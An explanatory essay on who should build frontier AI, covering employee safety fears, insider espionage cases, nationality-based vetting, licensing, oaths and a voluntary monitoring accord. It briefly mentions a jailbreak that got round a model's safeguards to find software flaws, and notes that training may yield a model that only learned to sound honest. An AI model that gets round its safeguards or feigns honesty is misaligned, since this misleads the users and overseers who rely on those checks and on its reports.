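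On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, so we can't tell from her report how many employees agreed. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also debate about keeping the most capable models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

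Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic agreed to stop training. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more time for security work.

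Money is unlikely to explain the employees' demand, because Anthropic had gone public five days earlier and an end to training would presumably destroy much of the value of its shares. Money may explain why people with such fears stay, although an employee who has sold her shares can also afford to resign. Mostly they seem to have lacked bargaining power. A threat by 700 people to leave could ruin a company, while an anonymous interview with a journalist only embarrasses it.

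That power may soon shrink further. According to the July statement, leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, R will fall sharply for most researchers, and executives will be able to ignore a walkout that would have ruined them in 2023. A company that relies on its staff to keep it honest would then lose that protection just as its models became most dangerous.

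### What would other employees have done?

Testing whether choosing staff for their values makes a company safer would require two similar companies facing the same decision, one with such staff and one without. None of these cases offers anything close to that comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to the Pentagon, but they also have different founders, investors and customers. Anthropic's founders chose its staff and also made the decision to refuse, so the staff's values and the refusal could have the same cause.

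The 2023 revolt at OpenAI is no more informative about hiring. Engineers chosen purely for their skill would have owned the same shares and received the same job offers, and they would probably have signed the letter too. The Maven protest succeeded, but nobody seems to have selected the staff involved for their values.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. Journalists hear about petitions and resignations but rarely about an engineer who privately talks her manager out of a bad idea. Executives may also drop plans before anyone else hears of them because they expect their staff to object. If committed employees do most of their good in these ways, the public record understates how useful they are.

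These cases can still help a company decide what to ask candidates. A person who loved her team at OpenAI and thought the mission depended on the company could have given a perfect answer to Anthropic's question about its stock going to zero, and then signed the 2023 letter. To detect that kind of loyalty, an interviewer could ask her what evidence would convince her that the company should close and leave the field to its rivals.

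## When should security checks or nationality decide who may work on AI?

Security vetting is meant to identify people who might steal, leak or sabotage, so an applicant's opinions about AI have little bearing on it. An employee who finds the company's mission statement naive may have always kept secrets, while one who fully agrees with it may sell a model's weights. He may even sell them because he agrees with it, if he thinks AI can only benefit humanity once several countries have it.

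Investigators therefore look more at people's circumstances than at their beliefs. For US government jobs with access to secrets, they follow guidelines called SEAD-4, whose factors include foreign influence, a preference for another country, and money troubles that would make a bribe tempting. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026) explains that US arms-export rules also let companies screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular trips, business interests, or continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens.

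An applicant can rehearse a speech about her values far more easily than she can fake ten years of bank statements. But the facts a security check finds are often ambiguous. For example, an applicant's regular calls to a Chinese citizen could be to her mother in Shanghai or to the intelligence officer who recruited her.

### The recorder behind the television

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in the company's executive conference room. Nine days later, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

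*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was not authorised to enter the room, and that he had asked an internal software tool about the company's meeting rooms, calendars and "leadership and exec" locations. They also allege that someone used a chatbot account linked to his spouse to ask about building a "continuous audio recorder". On October 5, company security allegedly found a second, similar recorder in his bag.

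Prosecutors have not proved the allegations against Alfozan in court or charged him with spying, but senior officials encouraged people to suspect espionage. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’: US judge orders release of Saudi engineer* reports that the FBI's director spoke of an attempt to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that prosecutors, in a November filing, described frequent contact between Alfozan and people affiliated with the Saudi government. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

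Prosecutors have also said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that a judge released him on a $1 million bond at a hearing on November 24 and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". A prosecutor said at the hearing that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. The trial is due to begin on January 20, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

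Even if the allegations are true, a check before hiring would have found little, because the conduct prosecutors describe took place about fourteen months after he joined. An investigator in 2025 could have established that he was Saudi and perhaps that he knew influential people in Saudi Arabia, which is true of many honest engineers. Ordinary limits on access would have been more likely to prevent the conduct. OpenAI could have locked the conference room to anyone without business there and withheld executives' meeting locations from engineers in its internal tools. It could also have searched the room regularly for devices. As it was, staff found the recorder about two days after OpenAI thinks someone installed it.

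### How much could one employee see?

Several former employees were not surprised by the news. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a story The Indian Express carried, that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository. Its size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Staff also kept research notes on Slack and GitHub, where many colleagues could read them.

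OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately, under strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain its model weights. It has also assigned more engineers to security. But the complaints date back to at least 2023, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology.

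Wide access to code also helps outsiders who break into employees' accounts. In July 2026, three researchers at a security firm, Hacktron AI, used a model made by Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached the shared code. OpenAI thanked them for reporting it. Stricter vetting of staff would not have stopped them, but giving each employee access to less code would have limited what they could see.

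Companies have a commercial reason to delay restricting access, since engineers work faster when they can read everything. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. RAND reviewed security rules in other fields, such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that the bodies behind the rules introduced them because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection.

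### People who change after joining

There was also no visible sign of the best-documented theft from an AI company when the employee was hired. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology to benefit China. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

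Google hired Ding in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). WRAL's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing AI Secrets for Chinese Firm* reports that, according to the indictment, a Chinese technology company started paying him $14,800 a month in June 2022, without his supervisors' knowledge. A security check in 2019 could not have found those payments, but another in 2023 might have. By November 2023, Ding was at an investor conference in Beijing, seeking money for his own start-up and boasting of his experience with Google's computing platform.

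A nationality rule can miss employees who spy for a foreign government, as happened at Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East. In December 2014, when he already worked there, a Saudi official began bribing him, starting with a watch that Abouammo later valued at $42,000. Townhall's *A Former Twitter Employee Has Been Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022) describes how he then looked up private information about the kingdom's critics. Prosecutors also accused a colleague, Ali Alzbarah, of taking data from more than 6,000 accounts. Alzbarah was Saudi, but Abouammo was an American citizen, according to the Slovenian broadcaster RTV SLO's *ZDA nekdanja zaposlena pri Twitterju obtožujejo vohunjenja za Savdsko Arabijo*. A ban on Saudi employees would have stopped only Alzbarah. Abouammo would have had much less private information to sell if Twitter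 had prevented partnerships managers from reading users' email addresses and phone numbers.

Experts surveyed before Ding's arrest generally supported background checks but did not treat them as a top priority. For *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, including Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, whether they agreed with 50 proposed safety practices. Rigorous checks on directors, senior executives and key employees ranked 32nd by average agreement, below protection against espionage (15th) and requiring at least two people to make critical decisions (23rd). On average, respondents favoured all 50 practices. The item on background checks did not mention nationality, so its result is not evidence of support for excluding foreigners.

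Those experts might rank the checks higher today, since AI companies now take spying much more seriously. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have advertised for counter-intelligence staff in the last couple of years, with most salaries between $200,000 and about $500,000. Much of this work begins after employees are hired. For example, Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer, teaches executives to recognise when a seemingly chance meeting at a gym or coffee shop may be an attempt to recruit or blackmail them.

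Executives may be the hardest people to protect through security checks, because they outrank the people checking on them. "Security teams don't have a veto," said Kathy Lavinder, who recruits such teams. Aernout Reijmer, a former head of security at the chip-equipment maker ASML, guessed that 90% of companies completely ignore the risk of an executive falling prey to a spy.

### Eighteen days in June

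The US government tried two very different approaches to these risks within a week. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop voluntary partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" that would help protect the most advanced models. The suggested forms of help included "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats and making data centres more secure.

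On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These were the same underlying model, but Mythos had some safeguards lifted and was available only to a limited group. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States because export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country, known as a "deemed export".

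The order does not seem to have arisen from suspicion of any employee. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that could help users find flaws in software. It argued that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

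If Anthropic was right about the reason, nationality was a poor way to decide who should lose access. An American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well as a foreign one. And any foreign employee who had helped build Fable's safeguards could no longer use the model to repair them.

On June 26 the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026), but it kept the restrictions on Fable. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30. In a letter cited by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them.

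Foreign staff at other companies still have reason to worry, because the settlement covered only those two models. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US companies from frontier models. They left the idea out of a June executive order after the industry objected.

### Stricter checks for greater access

The Just Security article describes an alternative to exclusion. Companies that handle sensitive exports have long used "technology control plans", written procedures that specify who may access controlled information and under what conditions. An AI company could adopt such a plan and investigate each employee in proportion to the damage they could do with their access.

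| What the employee can do | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, with no need for controlled information | Confirm the person's status and search the relevant watchlists |
| Question unreleased models, or test whether they can help with weapons or hacking | Also review travel, contacts and financial ties abroad |
| Move the raw weights or disable safeguards | Also use a detailed questionnaire, weigh the SEAD-4 factors and keep checking after hiring |

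The company would also record employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs. A log of opened files is not enough, because an employee could get a model to produce controlled information that was never in any file.

The idea of grading checks this way already exists in government. The *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, offers research organisations a matrix for judging risk while still encouraging them to welcome foreign scientists.

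Continuing checks would have given Google a reasonable chance of noticing Ding's second salary, but only if Google had put him in the strictest group. The files he took concerned data centres, and he did not need access to a model's weights to be useful to a rival. How well a graded scheme works therefore depends on how accurately the company predicts what a thief would want.

State law can also make it difficult to keep security assessments confidential. In California, an employer that commissions an investigator's report on an applicant must describe the inquiry to her, get her written consent and let her request a copy. Tom Lyons, who works on countering economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counter-intelligence assessment should not go to the candidate. One proposal is for the government to keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access.

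Keeping the reasons for a denial secret would protect the government's sources but make mistakes hard to correct. Suppose an investigator confuses an engineer with someone with the same name who works for a Chinese military laboratory. If the engineer never learns why she lost access, she cannot point out the error, and her manager cannot judge whether to believe her. The next company may ask the same agency and get the same answer. A fairer process would let her appeal to someone who has clearance to read the file but did not write it.

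Nationality would still matter under this scheme. A Chinese national may need an individual licence to work with controlled technology, and must stay away from that work while the application is pending. US policy is to deny such licences for technical data about weapons. The article therefore accepts that companies may have to keep some Chinese staff out of tests designed to make a model produce weapons information, while letting them use frontier models for other work.

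### The case for exclusion

A good argument for excluding people by nationality need not assume that foreigners are disloyal. A government can threaten an engineer's parents, and the threat will work better the more she loves them. An interview about her character would not reveal this danger, because she has no bad intentions. The government of her home country usually has more of this power over her than any other. Her past is also harder to check, since an American investigator can question a former landlord in Ohio but probably not one in Chengdu.

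Ding's conviction shows that China can benefit from stolen AI secrets, and there may be other cases. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* describes the indictment of three engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other companies and sending confidential data to places including Iran. Those charges are allegations too. But someone who fears the loss of a model that could help build weapons might reasonably refuse to wait for more convictions. Vetting is also bad at catching trained agents, so a crude rule that doesn't depend on an investigator's judgement has some appeal.

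The table illustrates how much such a rule would help a company that employs 600 citizens and 400 foreigners. Suppose each citizen has a 0.1% chance of eventually trying to steal the company's best model, each foreigner has a 0.5% chance, and these chances are independent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The table gives the chance that at least one person makes an attempt and has the access to succeed.

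| Policy | Chance of a theft |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 can reach the weights | 93% |
| All 1,000 can reach the weights, but the company employs only citizens | 63% |
| Only 20 can reach them, eight of whom are foreign | 5% |
| Only 20 can reach them, all citizens | 2% |
| Only 20 can reach them, eight of whom are foreign, and moving them takes two people | 0.1% |

Excluding all 400 foreigners in this example leaves the company in great danger, even though they are five times as likely to steal. It also removes 398 honest people, on average, for every two thieves. Restricting access to 20 people reduces the risk far more. Excluding foreigners from those 20 would cut the remaining risk by more than half, so the case for exclusion is strongest there. A two-person rule would cut it further without excluding anyone, because a theft would then require two thieves. In practice the improvement would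 be smaller, since a thief might deceive an honest colleague and a government might recruit two people.

Excluding foreign nationals to protect know-how would affect many researchers who need it to do their jobs, though know-how may seem a better reason for exclusion than weights because a two-person rule cannot protect what one person remembers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences earned their first degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Both figures appear in the Just Security article. They cover leading researchers rather than company staff, and many of the foreign-born will since have become citizens,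 so a ban would affect fewer people than the figures suggest.

A restriction based on nationality could still affect enough people to harm the companies it was meant to protect. China recruits AI researchers through programmes such as Qiming, and a Chinese engineer who has just lost her access in California would be an obvious recruit. Without stealing anything, she could take a job in Beijing and use what she had learned. If the company had kept her on and given her only the access her work required, China would have had to persuade her to betray her employer.

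## Should AI developers need a licence or swear an oath?

Unlike her nationality, passing an examination or making a promise is largely within an engineer's control. A state or a profession could require either from everyone who builds AI, whichever company employs them. No company's hiring process can stop an engineer who hid a dangerous fault from taking the same job at a careless rival, but losing her licence would.

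### What a licence involves

A doctor must pass examinations, practise under supervision for some years and follow a code of conduct. She loses her licence if she breaks the code badly enough. Some of these requirements would suit AI work better than others.

The examination would be an understanding test that outsiders set and mark. They would have less reason than a project's own members to mistake disagreement for ignorance, but they would need questions with settled answers. A board could fairly ask, for example, why a model that passed its tests might still misbehave in use. Asking how to make a superintelligent system safe would be unfair because researchers disagree about that, so the marks would depend on which theory the examiners preferred.

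Supervised practice would be easy to adopt, since many projects already have someone review a newcomer's work. A board might require two years of it before an engineer could approve a training run alone. This would catch more careless people than dishonest ones. Jia Tan worked diligently on xz for more than two years before putting a backdoor in it.

The code of conduct may be the most useful part of licensing, because it limits what a manager can get people to do. Suppose a manager wants any one of five engineers to approve a model that has failed a safety test. If each has a 30% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If the fear of losing their careers cuts each engineer's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one agrees falls to 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show why one engineer's refusal achieves little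 when her colleagues have no such code.

The code has force because engineers who break it can lose their licence. But a mistaken decision to revoke a licence would bar an honest engineer from working for any employer that requires one. Medical boards reduce this danger by allowing appeals and using milder penalties, such as extra training or limits on the kind of work a doctor may do.

### A proposal to license AI engineers

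*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) describes how licensing might work in the United States. The federal government would create a licensing board that included engineers and members of the public. The board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering, set technical and ethical standards, and discipline people who broke them. Anyone building a commercial AI product would need a licence, and people harmed by shoddy work could sue the engineer for malpractice.

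Sharma opens with the rush to build medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, and built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. A study she cites examined 62 models for diagnosing COVID or predicting its course, and found none fit for clinical use. A licence might well have helped, because the developers made basic errors in training and testing that a competent examiner would recognise. It would help less with frontier models, because they can have faults that even the most competent people do not know how to rule out.

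Some engineers object that AI has no scientific standards for a board to enforce. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and that a profession can forbid its worst practices long before it can prevent every error.

Her proposal exempts academic research and open-source work, on the grounds that neither involves selling a product to the public. Volunteers at a project like EleutherAI would therefore not need a licence. But an insider at a frontier company could steal or sabotage a model before its release. If the company could describe its internal use of the model as research, the licence requirement would not cover some of its most dangerous work.

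The technology author Neal Fishman would forbid any company or individual to create, train or substantially modify an AI system without a licence, according to EIN Presswire's *Technology and AI Luminary Neal Fishman Publishes Manifesto Calling for Global Licensing* (2026). Applicants would have to demonstrate "ethical fitness" as well as technical competence. A public authority would then be vetting applicants' character, and a government could easily find its critics unfit.

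### When Texas licensed software engineers

Software engineers had a similar argument in the 1990s. Communications of the ACM recounts that Texas had allowed only licensed people to call themselves engineers since 1937. In June 1998, the state's engineering board voted to add software engineering to the fields it licensed. The board asked two professional societies to help with the examination, but one of them, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), refused. Its council declared in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000, the ACM withdrew from a joint committee that it thought had become too closely associated with licensing.

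*Not Now, Not Like This*, in Communications of the ACM, explains the decision. The Texas board told an ACM panel that it wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety, but the panel concluded that nobody knew how to write a test that would do this. The Texas scheme also applied only to consultants, so it left out employees of companies that produced safety-critical software. Most of the panel feared that ACM's involvement would lull people into thinking the problem was solved.

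The examination was also a poor match for the work. The only legal route was to become a Professional Engineer, and according to Communications of the ACM, all candidates for that licence had to answer questions on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics.

Supporters of licensing disagreed with ACM that a field should mature before it introduces licensing. One column in Communications of the ACM argued that licensing has a good record of helping disciplines mature. A reader's letter to the same publication backed a compromise proposed by Boehm, who wanted ACM to withhold its endorsement but work with the sponsors of premature licensing to limit the damage.

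A national examination in software engineering began in 2013. NCEES, which ran it, reported that 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings and that only 19 people registered for April 2018. NCEES dropped the examination after April 2019. According to IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation, one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering examination, and many competent software engineers lacked the background for it.

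A simpler explanation is probably that most software engineers could find work without the licence. An AI licence that employers could ignore would probably attract few candidates too, so lawmakers would have to make it compulsory. They would still have to answer ACM's question about what passing the examination proves.

### Quality, prices and entry

Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, so there is plenty of experience to learn from. Critics complain that licences keep competitors out without improving the service. With fewer people to choose from, customers would probably pay more. Some rules are hard to defend. Sharma cites a finding that cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians.

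She argues that the critics generalise from horror stories, and that even the harshest of them accept that some licences are worth their drawbacks. The case for licensing is strongest where customers cannot judge the quality of the work themselves, which is true of AI. A hospital can't tell by looking at a diagnostic model whether its developers tested it properly.

But medicine, Sharma's main model, also shows how licensing can fail. Doctors have used their control of licensing boards to limit entry to the profession and to reserve for themselves tasks that other people could do. The boards often lack the staff and money to monitor doctors, so they tolerate poor care. Sharma proposes funding an AI board generously and letting a separate agency enforce its standards if engineers proved unwilling to punish each other.

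Barriers to entry could be especially harmful in AI, where useful people come from many fields. If the law had required a degree in AI, many of the technical staff who joined Anthropic without machine learning experience would have had to go back to university first, and some would not have bothered.

### What would an AI developer swear?

An oath costs very little and excludes almost nobody unless its wording is controversial. In 2018, the Microsoft executives Brad Smith and Harry Shum suggested that people who work on AI take an oath like the Hippocratic oath, according to BetaKit. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni drafted a version that year. *A Hippocratic Oath for Technologists* (Abbas, Senges and Howard, 2018) proposes an oath based on understanding a technology's ethical implications, telling the truth about what it can do, and acting responsibly.

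Such an oath is hard to word well. VentureBeat's *For the sake of us all, AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath* called for one as plain as "don't make AI that kills people". The Google employees who protested against Project Maven might happily have sworn that, but an engineer who believes military AI saves lives by deterring attacks could not, so the oath would in effect be a value commitment about war.

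Specific promises can also be impossible to keep. *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* (Suskind, 2025) proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Engineers would promise not to create tools that "cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed". Anyone who helps publish a model's weights would arguably break this promise, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Engineers would also promise to be open about the sources of their training data, but in most companies the employer decides whether to disclose them.

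The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and Artificial Intelligence (OCTAI) has avoided these problems by keeping its oath vague. People taking the oath in OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* would promise to bring "optimism and caution" to their work, approach it with humility and make it "governable". An engineer who dropped an inconvenient safety test could probably convince herself that she had kept all three promises.

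The Oxford drafters recognise that most people who work on AI have little power. In *Why does the world need an AI Oath?*, Drake hopes to influence the many staff who don't run companies but still make moral decisions every day. Nobody can formally swear the oath yet, because he and his colleagues want to take their time. People can sign an accompanying open letter, OCTAI's *Oxford Open Letter on AI*, which lists 97 confirmed signatories.

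### Do oaths make people more honest?

Some business graduates and Dutch bankers already take oaths, but studies of how well oaths work have had mixed results, according to IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) suspected that the wording might explain the differences, so they compared 21 oaths in one experiment (*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*).

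Researchers recruited 21,506 people in the UK and the US through a website for paid studies. Participants earned money by completing online tasks, then reported their earnings, which the researchers taxed at 35%. The science writer Emma Young explains that participants could lie to reduce their tax without repercussions. Some participants took one of the 21 oaths and others took none.

Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, while the other eleven had no significant effect. The best oath nearly halved evasion, which implies a drop from a little over 17% to around 9%. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, although the experts came closer. So a committee drafting an oath for AI developers should not assume that the most solemn wording will be the most effective.

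The experiment is relevant to AI work because nobody punished the participants who lied, and an AI project relies most on people's honesty when it can't check what they do. But the participants were tempted soon after taking the oath, during a short game, while an engineer might take hers at graduation and face her first serious temptation ten years later. The participants also knew when they were lying, whereas an engineer who shortens a safety test may sincerely believe that the model is safe.

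We can learn even less from the experiment about spies and saboteurs, who have already decided to deceive people. Suppose, very generously, that an oath halved the chance that each member of a team would do serious harm, from 1% to 0.5%. In a team of 300, the chance of having at least one harmful member would fall only from 95% to 78%.

An oath is more likely to help with small, tempting lies. For example, a company could ask an engineer to promise, just before she submits test results, that they include every failure she knows about. This is much closer to what participants did in the experiment than a general vow to serve humanity. The company could compare reports from engineers who made the promise with reports from those who didn't, and continue asking for it only if it worked.

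### Checking the design

Licences and oaths help only if individual engineers have some influence over how an AI behaves. Bill Hibbard wanted careful screening for the teachers of young AIs, but he doubted that engineers would have enough influence. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003), he attacked the Singularity Institute's claim that government regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers. He answered that trusting individuals' good intentions had proved dangerous in the past. He also argued that the corporations and governments that owned the largest computers would choose their AIs' values, whatever the researchers wanted. He called for a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce regulations.

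Later that month, in a message to the SL4 mailing list, Hibbard explained that designers would have to satisfy the regulators that their designs were safe. He also replied to a list of objections, including these:

| Objection | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| Officials could not understand the designs | Governments employ very clever people, and the designers would have to do the convincing |
| Unsafe projects that ignored the rules would win | They would have to hide their computers and staff, while governments could give safe projects enormous resources |
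| Some countries might not regulate | This is a disturbing problem, but democracies are richer and may build safe AI first |
| Nobody can know what an AI is thinking | Regulators can still predict that it will try to satisfy the values its designers gave it |
| AIs could be no cleverer than regulators can understand | Once people have safe AIs, those can design and check more intelligent ones |

His point about hiding holds up well, because training a frontier model now takes data centres that are very hard to conceal. His answer about an AI's thoughts looks much weaker. Developers can reward honest answers in training and still get a model that has learned only to sound honest, so a regulator could know exactly what they rewarded without knowing what the model learned. He offered little more than hope about other countries.

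Hibbard's rule works better than a personal licence when nobody knows how to make AI safe. Under his rule, the regulator refuses to allow a system unless someone can show that it is safe. A licensing board could still hand out licences without that knowledge, and the public may take them as a guarantee. But his rule could also block useful systems whose designers can't prove them harmless.

Hinton made a similar proposal in October 2026. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that he wants companies to convince a federal regulator that their AI products are safe before releasing them, as drug companies must. He estimated that convincing the regulator takes about $1 billion worth of work for a drug. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until guidelines are in place, according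 to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What six companies promised the White House

The US government has so far settled for a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on the safety of frontier models. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its main terms. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and have both an internal team and an independent outside auditor check that the monitoring works. A board committee should oversee everyone involved.

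The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). This makes it rather like an oath sworn by companies.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review their compliance by then.

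None of these terms requires individual engineers at the six companies to pass a test, hold a licence or promise anything, although their employers' new controls may restrict or record what they do.

The accord does not settle who is fit to be an auditor. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, auditors who want to be rehired have a reason to be lenient.

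Auditors' beliefs have already made officials distrust them. Eastland reports that administration officials had been wary of the groups best suited to auditing because many safety reviewers had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. These officials worried about people who take the dangers of AI too seriously, and Anthropic's interviewers seem to have the opposite worry. An auditor could address both concerns by publishing her methods so that someone with different opinions could repeat her tests.

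A licence might suit auditors better than engineers. There are fewer auditors, and their job is to give assurances that others rely on. A licensing board would still struggle to say what a successful audit proves about a model, but it could find out whether an auditor had run the tests she reported, and take away her licence if she hadn't.
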